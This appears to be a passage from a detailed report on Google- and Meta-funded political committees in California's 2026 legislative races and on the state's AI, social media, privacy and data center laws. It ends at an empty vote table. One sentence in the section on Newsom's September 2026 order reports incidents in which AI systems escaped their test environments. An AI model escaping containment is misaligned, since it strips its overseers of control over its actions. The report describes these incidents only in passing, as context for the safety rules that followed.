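### Why Meta might pay for a joint committee as well

Any explanation of why Meta funded a shared committee as well as putting $20 million into Meta California is inference. One plausible motive is cost, since Google gave a dollar to support the same candidates for every dollar of Meta's original gift.

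Meta may also have wanted to be less conspicuous. Meta California has the company's name in its title, and its mailers have to identify Meta as the funder. A careful reader would normally find Meta named on the labels of California Leads' mailers too, but a message from two competing companies looks more like the position of an industry, and a voter who distrusts Facebook may not feel the same about Google.

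I think the committee's Democratic staff is a stronger reason. Meta California promised to help candidates of either party, and a Democrat in a tight primary might not want support from a group that also backs Republicans. Help from a committee whose spokesperson had advised a Democratic governor would be easier to defend. Meta could keep its own committee for the governor's race, for ballot measures and for any candidate Google didn't want to support.

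A more ordinary explanation may be that Conway or Click proposed a shared fund and Google and Meta agreed. If the record of a $50,000 gift in June 2025 is right, Meta was paying into California Leads before it moved the $20 million to its own committee in July. That is weak evidence that Meta did not see California Leads as an afterthought.

### Other companies and the unions

Airbnb and Uber were funding state elections before Google and Meta set up their joint committee. Airbnb put $17 million into its main committees in 2025, more than eight times its total for the previous cycle, and said it would support local and state candidates who would help tourism. Uber gave the Uber Innovation PAC $30 million in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In a State Senate race between two Democrats that year, Uber spent $278,000 supporting Laura Richardson and another $278,000 opposing Michelle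 Chambers. California Leads and Grow California used much the same method on a larger scale in 2026.

Outside spending on legislative races was already rising when they entered. Outside groups spent $51.5 million on these races between 1 September 2024 and the eve of that year's election, 29% more than over the same period in 2022, according to CalMatters (2024).

Leading the Future, a national network of pro-AI super PACs, had wider aims. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, who has worked for prominent Democrats and is a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a conservative consulting firm, according to Fortune (2025). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million of the $50.8 million reported in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Politico's figure of more than $100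 million probably includes pledges. Conway is also a donor to the network, which links it to California Leads.

The network had talked of starting a California super PAC, and in February Vlasto said that "everything is on the table." Citation Needed, a newsletter with a database of tech industry political money, records California spending by two of the network's affiliates, all of it on federal races. In US House races, Think Big spent $599,280 for the Democrat Jimmy Panetta, and American Mission spent $400,130 for the Republican Jay Obernolte. I have seen no sign that the network became a significant spender on races for the state Legislature.

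Two of the largest union committees belong to branches of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). By June 2026 the committee of SEIU Local 2015, which represents long-term care workers, had raised $8.4 million and spent $8.1 million, according to Transparency USA. The union's state council had raised $7.1 million and spent $5.1 million through a committee called SEIU California State Council for Working People. Those totals cover ballot measures and other offices as well as legislative races.

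The figures in the table mix money received with money spent and cover different periods, so they show the scale of each committee but cannot be used to rank the committees.

| Committee | Main funders | Money | Aim | Offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Leads | Google, Meta | $17 million spent by November 2026 | Elect "pragmatic" candidates | Legislature |
| Grow California | Chris Larsen, Tim Draper | $24 million spent by November 2026 | Counter organized labor | Legislature |
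| Meta California | Meta | $20 million received in July 2025 | Elect supporters of the tech industry | Any state office; has also funded a ballot measure |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | $45 million received in September 2025 | Elect supporters of AI and the tech industry | State offices in several states |
| Airbnb's committees | Airbnb | $17 million received in 2025 | Promote tourism | Local and state offices |
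| Uber Innovation PAC | Uber | $30 million received in 2024 | Elect Democrats sympathetic to Uber | Legislature |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | $50.8 million raised by the start of 2026 | Business-friendly AI rules | Congress, in its known California spending |
| SEIU Local 2015 | The local and its national union | $8.4 million raised by June 2026 | Elect allies of labor | Legislature, ballot measures |
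| SEIU California State Council | SEIU's state council | $7.1 million raised by June 2026 | Elect allies of labor | Legislature, governor, ballot measures |

Given these figures, Larsen's description of business as the weaker side is hard to accept for the 2026 legislative races. Johnson and Kimelman found that tech interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups active in those races, and partly or fully funded five of the ten biggest spenders. Older industries also spent money. The Chamber of Commerce's committee, whose top donors are the utilities Edison and PG&E, spent $1.8 million opposing one State Senate candidate, John Erickson.

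But the two SEIU committees are only part of labor's strength. Unions often pool their money in a committee for one candidate, as they did for Lopez. The FPPC's list shows almost $2.5 million from the ten largest donors to her committee, most of them unions, and $1.1 million from business groups to Penaloza's. That comparison overstates the unions' advantage because it leaves out what California Leads and Grow California spent directly on the race.

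Labor also had far more money than it spent on legislators. The California Teachers Association alone put $60.5 million into Proposition 3, a measure to extend a tax on high incomes that pays for schools and health care. That is almost one and a half times what California Leads and Grow California spent combined. Unions can also ask their members to knock on doors, which corporate committees can't match with money.

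## The California laws and bills that matter to Google and Meta

California regulates Google and Meta as AI developers, advertising businesses, social media platform owners, employers and data center operators. Between 2024 and 2026 the Legislature passed bills affecting all of these activities. Bills that began in the Senate are labeled SB, and those that began in the Assembly are labeled AB. Google and Meta, the main funders of California Leads, had a stake in these bills, but that doesn't prove why they gave, since the PAC describes its aims as broader than technology policy.

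Both companies also lobbied lawmakers directly. Meta spent at least $4.6 million in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010, according to CalMatters. Google spent more than $3.5 million, down from $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. Together, the companies spent less on lobbying in 2025 than the $10 million they gave California Leads that year.

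Google's views on particular bills are harder to establish than Meta's. By September 2025 it had registered to lobby on 17 bills that year but had stated a public position on only one, about online age verification, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*. Trade groups often argued against bills that affected Google. The company reported paying almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) for lobbying that year, and $2,500 to the technology association TechNet. But these groups have many members, so their opposition to a bill doesn't prove that Google opposed it too.

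### Safety rules for the largest AI models

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, was the first major attempt to regulate "frontier" models, the largest and most capable AI systems. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill aimed to prevent disasters such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

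Wiener argued that the leading companies had already promised to test their models for such dangers, and that a law would make them keep that promise. Google and Meta both opposed the bill. Meta in particular feared liability for what other people did with its models, which it released for anyone to download and modify. Amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but Meta still opposed the bill.

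Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, so it could miss dangerous uses of small models while imposing strict rules on harmless uses of large ones. He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It has no shutdown or audit requirement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for Google or Meta.

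Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it, while Google had stated no public position on the bill by the time it reached his desk. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says the bill survived fierce opposition from the industry's lobbyists. Both accounts can be true, since a company risks very little by praising a law that has already passed.

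In September 2026 Newsom signed two more AI bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the companies they audit. The AI company Anthropic supported both, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Connecticut and Virginia already had similar frameworks (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

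Newsom went further on 18 September, after a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their test environments. He ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They are summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and they would change the companies' position in several ways:

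- The state would set minimum safety standards, where SB 53 lets each company write its own plan.
- Independent testing would become compulsory during training and development as well as after release.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

The cap would probably be the most intrusive for Google and Meta, because it could restrict research inside a laboratory even if the company never released the model. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised the recommendations but noted that they leave lawmakers to decide who selects and pays the independent verifiers. Those details will affect how strict the system is, because a company that could choose its own verifier would face a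 much weaker check than one that had to accept the state's choice.

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed a proposal to cover companies that invest heavily in AI research even if their revenue is low. Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million, so the change would matter more to their younger competitors.

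### Chatbots and children

Teenagers use both companies' chatbots, and Meta came under particular scrutiny. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta said it had removed the passages.

Two bills on the subject reached Newsom that autumn. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, applies to "companion" chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can sustain something like a relationship with the user. Operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Padilla presented these as basic safeguards for products already reaching children, and Newsom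 signed the bill.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the product would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. A chatbot's answers vary with each conversation, so a developer can make harmful answers rare but can hardly guarantee that none will occur. Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Its supporters accepted that risk because they believed companies shouldn't offer children a product they couldn't ensure was safe.

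Industry groups ran most of the campaign against AB 1064. TechNet paid for ads opposing the bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project, and the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran more than 90 online ads in California over three months for a little over $50,000. TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending about $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025. Those totals cover all of the groups' work in Sacramento, so they don't show how much the industry spent on this bill.

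In 2026 Bauer-Kahan co-wrote SB 1119, which took a different approach. It requires time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources and safety plans, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the child's parents. That will probably push companies toward accounts that link a child to a parent, since operators need to know who the parents are to alert them.

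WilmerHale adds that SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue the company. State agencies or the attorney general enforce most other 2026 technology laws, so SB 1119 exposes chatbot companies to unusually many potential plaintiffs. OpenAI nevertheless supported the bill, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to AI tools, which AB 1064 might have cut off. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September.

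### What social media companies owe to minors

Google's YouTube and Meta's Facebook and Instagram earn money from the time people spend on them, and lawmakers have passed several laws to limit that time for children. SB 976, a 2024 law, restricts feeds that use personal data to choose what a minor sees next, unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade association that includes both companies, sued on free speech grounds. A federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025, and Google and Meta filed their own suits two months later.

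AB 56, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires warning labels about the mental health risks of social media. From January 2027, a young user will see one at the start of each day and a longer one after three hours. Bauer-Kahan, its author, compared the labels to those on tobacco. Google had registered to lobby on such labels without disclosing whether it supported or opposed them.

Both companies supported another 2025 law, AB 1043, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It requires makers of operating systems and app stores to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to pass an age bracket to the apps on it. Google and Meta had disagreed on this issue elsewhere. Meta wanted app stores to verify ages and obtain parents' consent, as Utah and Texas had decided to require. Google, which runs one of the two main app stores, objected that this shifted Meta's responsibilities onto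 others. AB 1043 suited both companies better because it gives apps like Instagram the user's age bracket but doesn't make app stores check identity documents.

The September 2026 laws were tougher. AB 1709 requires social media companies either to remove "addictive" features, such as autoplay and endlessly scrolling pages, for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. The legislators who wrote the bill argued that it would force companies to act on a teenage mental health crisis. Newsom said that parents "can't compete with the algorithms."

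Meta objected that personalization makes its platforms valuable to teenagers and helps it show them content suitable for their age. This is a reasonable point about recommendations, but it does little to defend autoplay, which Meta could turn off while still filtering what teenagers see. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often disagrees with both companies, asked Newsom to veto the bill. It argued that the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would effectively ban social media for children under 16 and cut them off from "essential information and experiences," as Lecher reports.

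Another law in the package may carry more financial risk because it lets courts penalize large social media companies up to $1 million for each child they negligently harm. Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, who said early in 2026 that the industry's new political money scared him, helped write it. A third law, AB 226, replaces a 2022 law on the design of online services for children with a stricter version. NetChoice had challenged the 2022 law in court.

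Lawsuits also pose such risks. A few weeks before Newsom signed these laws, Meta settled a 2023 lawsuit in which California and 28 other states accused it of deliberately designing features to addict children. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion, according to ABC News. That maximum is more than 250 times the $70 million that Meta originally put into California Leads and its own two committees. Friendlier legislators could not have ended that lawsuit, but they could influence the laws that future lawsuits rely on.

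### Browser privacy

Since 2018, California law has given consumers the right to tell a business not to sell or share their personal information. Using this right is tedious because people normally have to make the request on each website separately. AB 566, another of Lowenthal's bills, requires browsers to offer a setting that sends the request automatically to every site a person visits. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already had this setting, but Google's Chrome, the most widely used browser, did not. Google makes most of its money from advertising that depends on personal information.

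In April 2025, Google emailed small business owners and asked them to sign a petition against AB 566. The email claimed that the bill would make it harder for them to reach customers with online ads. One recipient, Navah Hopkins, lived in Rhode Island. The petition came from the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that lists Google and Amazon as funders, and did not carry Google's name. Lowenthal learned of the campaign only when a reporter asked him about it, and he told The Markup that his office had received no signatures.

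CalChamber openly opposed AB 566. It argued that the bill was unclear and hard to implement, and that browsers already competed to offer good privacy controls. The Connected Commerce Council presented two online business owners, one of whom worried that customers who opted out of some emails would also miss her discounts. But the bill concerned selling data to other companies or sharing it with them, not a shop's own mailing list. A stronger objection is that more people would opt out if it took one click, which would make targeted advertising less effective for small sellers. The sponsors would not dispute that more people would opt out, since the bill was meant to make opting out easy.

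Before the final vote, Lowenthal delayed the requirement until 2027 and added liability protections for browser companies. He attributed the changes to "colleagues and stakeholders" and did not say whether Google had asked for them. Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

Newsom had vetoed a broader version of AB 566 in 2024 that also covered mobile operating systems, saying that no major one offered such a setting and that developers should settle design questions before regulators did. The Markup credits Google with blocking that version after a similar email campaign, which Newsom's stated reasons neither confirm nor rule out. AB 566 covers only browsers, so Google didn't have to change its Android phones as well.

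Meta makes no major browser, so it had less reason to lead the opposition. But it had an interest in the outcome, because its advertising also uses data about what people do on other companies' websites.

### Automated decisions at work

The labor federation's main concern was the use of software to manage workers. SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to tell workers when automated systems were used to make decisions about them, and to keep a person involved in decisions to discipline or fire. Supporters argued that nobody should lose a job because of a calculation that no human had checked. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it was too broad because employers would have had to give notice even when using harmless tools.

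McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026." It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire someone. CalChamber led the opposition and complained that the bill's vague definitions would make compliance difficult. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, the last day he could act.

The Governor of California's announcement that day, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), includes a statement from Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, celebrating three other new laws: SB 951, AB 1331 and AB 1883. Employers will have to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and they may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. Gonzalez described the four laws as the first of their kind in the country. They were a modest share of the two dozen AI bills she had promised.

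These laws affect Google and Meta less directly than the rules on models or social media do, and unions have a much larger stake in them than either company. Both companies are large employers, and Google also sells AI services to other businesses, which may now want proof that a human can review the software's recommendations.

### Data centers

The data centers that train and run AI models use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. California has nearly 300 data centers, with another 54 planned, according to *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026). In a July 2026 poll by the Public Policy Institute of California, nearly three-quarters of respondents opposed building an AI data center in their community. Oakley, Gilroy and Richmond had temporarily halted new projects by September.

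Newsom signed seven bills on the subject on 21 September:

| Bills | Subject | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 886, SB 1168, AB 2383 | Electricity | Direct state regulators to set rates that make data centers pay for their grid connections and upgrades |
| AB 2469 | Water, before approval | Stops local governments from approving a project until the developer discloses its expected water use |
| AB 1577, AB 2619 | Reporting | Require new reports on data centers, including their water sources and consumption |
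| SB 887 | Environmental review | Ends blanket exemptions for data centers |

Developers must also pay for the upgrades needed to supply their projects with water, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). But under SB 887, courts can handle lawsuits against a project more quickly if it meets state standards for energy and water and doesn't shift costs to other customers.

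The sponsors wanted to keep households from paying for the industry's growth through their utility bills. For example, if a utility spent $100 million on new lines for one data center and spread the cost over a million customers, each would pay $100 for equipment that most of them would never use. Charging the data center instead would spare the other customers that cost.

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the bills and argued that more regulation could make California less competitive. That could well be true of some projects, because companies can build many data centers in other states. The argument is less persuasive to residents who would rather not have a data center nearby. Democrats passed the bills largely without Republican votes.

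### The industry's case against many state rules

Companies argue that dozens of rules, written by different legislators and then by different states, slow down useful products, even though each rule may look reasonable alone. A company has to work out which rules apply, build a version of its product that satisfies all of them, and hold back features whose legal status is unclear.

California's own laws provide an example. AB 1709 protects social media users under 16, while SB 1119 protects chatbot users under 18. Meta offers a chatbot inside Instagram, so it will have to divide its users into at least three groups:

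| Age | Limits on "addictive" social media features | Limits on chatbots for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | Yes | Yes |
| 16 or 17 | No | Yes |
| 18 and over | No | No |

If another state set its limits at 14 and 17, the same app would need five groups. This adds costs, especially for small companies without large legal departments. Google and Meta can afford the expense more easily than most of their competitors, and some complicated rules may even protect them from smaller rivals.

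The argument is weaker against the frontier safety laws. Only a handful of companies train models large enough for SB 53 to apply, and they already write much of what it requires them to publish. Lawmakers can also simplify compliance without weakening protection. The age brackets in AB 1043, which both companies supported, separate users under 16 from those who are 16 or 17, so an app can use the same age signal to comply with both of the new laws.

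A single national law would remove most of these conflicts, and many companies say they want one. They disagree with the sponsors of the California bills about what should happen until Congress passes one. The sponsors point out that Congress has had years to do so and that waiting would leave companies to regulate themselves.

### The fight over state laws in Washington

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. Such a law could override state AI laws, because federal law prevails when the two conflict or when Congress reserves a subject for itself. One favorable vote in Congress could therefore help Google and Meta more than dozens in the California legislature.

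In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar provision to the annual defense bill.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome, and called for legislation to override such laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so California's laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. The order also said the legislation should allow state laws that protect children and many state rules on data centers. Legislation written that way would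 not have overridden much of what California passed in 2026.

In late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding on his last bills of the year, executives from leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. Newsom called leaving regulation to the companies "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse." By early December, Congress had still not overridden state AI laws.

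### Newsom's vetoes and his successor

Newsom's reputation as a governor who would stop the worst bills, from the industry's point of view, rested on several important vetoes. But he later signed something on the same subject in each of these five cases:

| Bill he vetoed | Law he signed later | What the later law does |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, frontier AI safety (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Requires published safety plans and incident reports |
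| Browser and phone privacy (2024) | AB 566 (2025) | Requires an opt-out setting in browsers only |
| AB 1064, chatbots for minors (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) | Sets time limits, audits and alerts to parents |
| SB 7, automated decisions at work (2025) | SB 947 (2026) | Bars discipline or firing based solely on software |
| Water use of data centers (2025) | AB 2469 and AB 2619 (2026) | Require disclosure by developers and operators |

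He vetoed other technology bills too, so these five can't show how often a veto held. They do suggest that a veto on a prominent subject delayed regulation by a year or two and often led to a narrower law. The delay helped the companies, but the narrowing probably helped them more. Chatbot companies, for instance, can accept time limits far more easily than a duty to ensure that a product never gives a harmful answer.

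Legislators negotiate most of those details before a bill reaches the governor, so a company that expects some law to pass has good reason to care who sits in the Legislature, even if the governor is friendly. The members who passed the 2026 laws had won their seats before California Leads spent anything on an election.

Xavier Becerra, a former state attorney general, defeated the Republican Steve Hilton in November and will succeed Newsom in January 2027. In September, neither candidate would commit to firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements that Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

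After the election he was much more specific. He called Newsom's November recommendations a starting point and promised to move quickly on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority." He added that the companies "do not get to grade their own safety." Meta had helped fund a committee supporting him and probably hoped for a different position. He has not said how strict the standards should be or who should choose the verifiers, so the companies can still lobby on both questions.

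Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted legislation based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an order the following week to help agencies prepare for it. He did not name the lawmakers, but Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, points to two senators with proposals of this kind. Josh Becker's bill would regulate the pace of AI development, and McNerney's would set safety standards and require evaluations.

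Newsom would like a special session, which could bring the laws into force sooner, but Becerra is more likely to decide whether to call one. The new Legislature, including the candidates California Leads helped in 2026, is due to be sworn in on 7 December.

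## How the money was used in the June primary

The candidates California Leads supported had to finish in the top two on 2 June to reach the general election. The committee spent $8.84 million from January through June, according to *Thank U, next*, an article openly hostile to the committee in the trial lawyers' magazine Advocate. That is slightly more than half of the $17 million it had spent by November.

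The magazine reports that Grow California spent $15.88 million over the same six months. That brings the two committees' spending to $24.7 million, although the article gives the total as $23 million. Davisite's mid-June estimate was just over $14 million, which implied that most of their spending came after the primary. The magazine's figures are more reliable because they are exact to the dollar and probably come from the committees' half-yearly statements. On those figures, the two committees had spent about 60% of their eventual $41 million by 30 June.

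### Open seats and local candidates

At least five of the Assembly districts where one or both committees spent money had no incumbent running. In Districts 65 and 67 the sitting members had reached their term limits, and in Districts 12, 35 and 68 they were running for other offices.

Outside spending has more effect in a race for an open seat. Voters usually have some opinion of an incumbent, who also tends to have the party's support and plenty of campaign money. An open seat may draw several Democrats who are little known outside their own cities, and a dozen mailers may provide most of what a voter learns about any of them. The winner can also stay for a long time, since the twelve-year limit would allow a new member elected in 2026 to serve until 2038.

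The three California Leads candidates whose funding is best documented all sat on city councils, in Cerritos, Santa Ana and Bakersfield. The Phoenix Project says the two committees' successful candidates were local politicians with no connection to the technology industry. A council member already has supporters and a record to advertise, so the committee doesn't have to introduce an unknown candidate to voters.

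The method involves both helping one Democrat and pushing the less favored Democrat into third place. The second part is easier where a strong Republican is likely to take one of the two places on the November ballot, as in District 67, which Kamala Harris carried by only 10 points in 2024. In a more heavily Democratic district, a Democrat targeted by heavy hostile advertising can still advance by finishing second.

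Grow California ran into this problem in District 12, north of San Francisco, which Harris carried by 56 points. Davisite reports that the committee spent more than $500,000 on advertising against Jackie Elward, a union-backed member of the Rohnert Park city council. She still advanced to face Marin County Supervisor Eric Lucan in November. Jessie Lopez also advanced in District 68, which Harris carried by 22 points. The attacked candidate failed to advance only in District 67, the least Democratic of the three. Three races are too few to establish a rule, but the results are what one would expect from the arithmetic of the top-two primary.

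In the Davisite article, Judy Tipple counts eight races in which Grow California used this approach, and says public-sector and service unions had backed every candidate it opposed. That fits Larsen's stated aim of countering labor, and suggests that Grow California chose its targets more for their union support than for their views on AI. California Leads worked in at least two of the same districts, 67 and 68.

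### The candidates California Leads supported

The Phoenix Project gives the committee's spending on three Assembly candidates. The table adds how each district voted for president in 2024.

| Candidate | District | 2024 result | California Leads' spending | June result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrae Gonzales, Bakersfield council member | 35 | Harris by 0.4 points | More than $1.66 million | Advanced |
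| Mark Pulido, Cerritos council member | 67 | Harris by 10.4 points | More than $1.25 million | Advanced in second place, eliminating Ada Briceño |
| David Penaloza, Santa Ana council member | 68 | Harris by 22.3 points | More than $820,000 | Advanced, as did Jessie Lopez |

These sums come to about $3.7 million, or 42% of what California Leads spent in the first half of the year. The rest went to other candidates and to costs such as polling and staff. The other candidates included Esmeralda Soria, a sitting Assembly member running for the State Senate. Press coverage has concentrated on a few races in Southern California, but the committee's 24-hour reports to the state would give a complete list of candidates and amounts.

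California Leads spent the largest of the three sums in District 35, the least safe seat. A Republican could plausibly have won there in November, so electing a moderate required more than beating another Democrat in June. The committee was therefore also helping Democrats hold a competitive seat in Bakersfield, which is missing from the usual description of it as a group that picks winners in safe Democratic seats. Spending on Gonzales in the spring could help in both elections, since voters who learned his name in May might remember it in the fall.

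The Phoenix Project also says, misleadingly, that Lopez "lost by less than 1,000 votes". She must have finished in the top two in June, because she was on the ballot in November and won the seat. The figure presumably refers to how far she finished behind Penaloza. Grow California had spent more than $1.1 million on digital and television advertisements against her, and the two Democrats faced each other again in November.

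### Advertisements about housing, with little about technology

According to the Phoenix Project, both committees used detailed polling and avoided mentioning the technology industry, particularly AI. California Leads' advertisements for Gonzales showed a union electrician and other working people speaking in his favor. Grow California's advertisements for Pulido used similar testimonials and stressed his ties to the area.

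The candidates' own campaigns raised much the same issues. Pulido talked about schools, affordable housing and public safety. Penaloza promised middle-class housing and job training, and Gonzales wanted to help people buy a first home. A voter could not have learned from these themes that the outside money came from companies with a stake in AI bills.

The Phoenix Project wants to show that the committees hid their purpose, so its account needs some care. But an advertisement promoting AI would have helped its case against them, so it would probably have quoted one if it had found one. The account's weakness is that it describes California Leads' advertising for only one candidate.

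The donors had good reason to keep technology, including AI, out of the message. In *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races* (Greene, 2026), Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, says that a visible link to the tech industry can hurt a candidate because voters in both parties are skeptical of it. The article also cites a 2024 Pew survey in which nearly 80% of Americans said social media companies had too much influence in politics.

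Other industries also fund committees whose names don't mention the industry. In District 67, Airbnb's committee was called Citizens for an Affordable California Supporting Mark Pulido for Assembly. Hotel and restaurant groups funded Working Families and Small Businesses for Mark Pulido, along with a sister committee against Briceño. The funders of California Leads were easier to identify because its spring mailers had to name Google and Meta, which almost every voter has heard of, while far fewer would recognize Larsen or Draper.

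### The race in Assembly District 67

District 67 covers Cerritos, Artesia and Hawaiian Gardens in Los Angeles County, and Buena Park, Cypress, La Palma and parts of Anaheim and Fullerton in Orange County. Most of its voters live in Orange County. Four Democrats and two Republicans ran in the primary.

Briceño was co-president of UNITE HERE Local 11, a union that represents hotel workers. She had also led the Orange County Democratic Party, which probably helped her win the party's county and state endorsements. The departing member, Quirk-Silva, endorsed Ali Taj, a former mayor of Artesia. The leading Republican, Paulo Morales, was a former police officer and council member in Cypress.

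The two main Democrats had spent similar amounts by 18 April. Briceño's campaign had spent $474,000 and had $267,000 left, while Pulido's had spent $436,000 and had $110,000 left, according to Voice of OC, a nonprofit news site in Orange County. Without outside spending, Briceño would have had more money for the last six weeks.

Outside groups had begun to spend heavily on 9 April, according to Wolffe. Hews (2026), writing in a Cerritos newspaper four days before the primary, totaled the filings up to 29 May. Crystal Zermeño of the advocacy group California Common Good gave later figures in a commentary, CalMatters' *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026). Together, the three accounts show how the spending grew:

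| Spender | By early May | By 29 May | Whole primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow California | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.1 million |
| California Leads | $1.2 million | $1.26 million | $1.2 million |
| Airbnb's committee | $677,000 | Nearly $1 million | $1.2 million |
| All outside groups | About $5 million | Nearly $9 million | About $10 million |

California Leads did almost all of its spending by early May, when counties were sending ballots to voters. It then nearly stopped, while Grow California more than doubled its spending. The reports do not include a reason. California Leads may have planned a short campaign to make Pulido better known, or it may have seen that others would pay for the rest.

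Grow California spent $2.6 million of its $4.1 million supporting Pulido and $1.5 million opposing Briceño. Voice of OC named Meta among the companies funding advertisements against Briceño, but its own breakdown lists California Leads only as a supporter of Pulido. The groups attacking her by early May were Airbnb's committee and committees funded mainly by hotels, restaurants and landlords.

Many of these groups had reasons unrelated to AI for opposing Briceño. The California Hotel and Lodging Association spent nearly $900,000 helping Pulido or opposing Briceño, the leader of a union that bargains with the association's members. Airbnb faced opposition from Anaheim residents unhappy about short-term rentals. The California Apartment Association helped fund a group that spent $700,000 against Briceño. The Chamber of Commerce's committee spent more than $325,000 and Uber's more than $264,000,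 most of it against her.

Outside groups also spent about $325,000 against Taj, who had almost no outside support. As of early May, Voice of OC had found no outside spending for or against him, so the attacks came late. Taj and Pulido came from neighboring cities and competed for some of the same voters. Taking votes from Taj may have been a cheaper way to help Pulido than winning over Briceño's supporters, though none of the groups has explained its reasons.

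#### How much each side spent

The published totals differ because Wolffe's $9.2 million covers only spending for Pulido or against Briceño. By 29 May, Briceño had received nearly $750,000 in outside support: about $287,000 from a committee tied to the Hawaiian Gardens casino, $261,000 from one tied to a casino in Commerce, and more than $200,000 from her union. Adding that to Wolffe's figure gives just under $10 million, which matches Zermeño's total.

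Zermeño claims that about 98% of the money went toward electing Pulido, but the correct share is about 92%. At 98%, only $200,000 would be left for Briceño, roughly what her union alone spent. Greene's figure of almost $250,000 from California Leads for Pulido is also wrong, or perhaps covers only part of the spending, because a month earlier Voice of OC had already found more than $1.2 million.

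California Leads supplied about one-seventh of the $9.2 million that outside groups spent on Pulido's side, and Grow California supplied nearly half. Pulido's own campaign spent about $600,000, so outside groups spent about $15 for every dollar it spent. Briceño's campaign and her outside supporters together had about $1.5 million, not counting anything she raised after 18 April.

Zermeño says Anaheim residents remarked on social media about the flood of mailers, texts, calls and streaming advertisements. She says outside spending was more than triple what it was the last time the seat was open. Outside spending on Pulido's side alone came to about $35 per registered voter in the district.

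#### The vote

Pulido led Briceño by 2,292 votes in a count that the California Secretary of State published on 9 June in *State Assembly District 67*. Some ballots had not yet been processed.

| Candidate | Los Angeles County | Orange County | District | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
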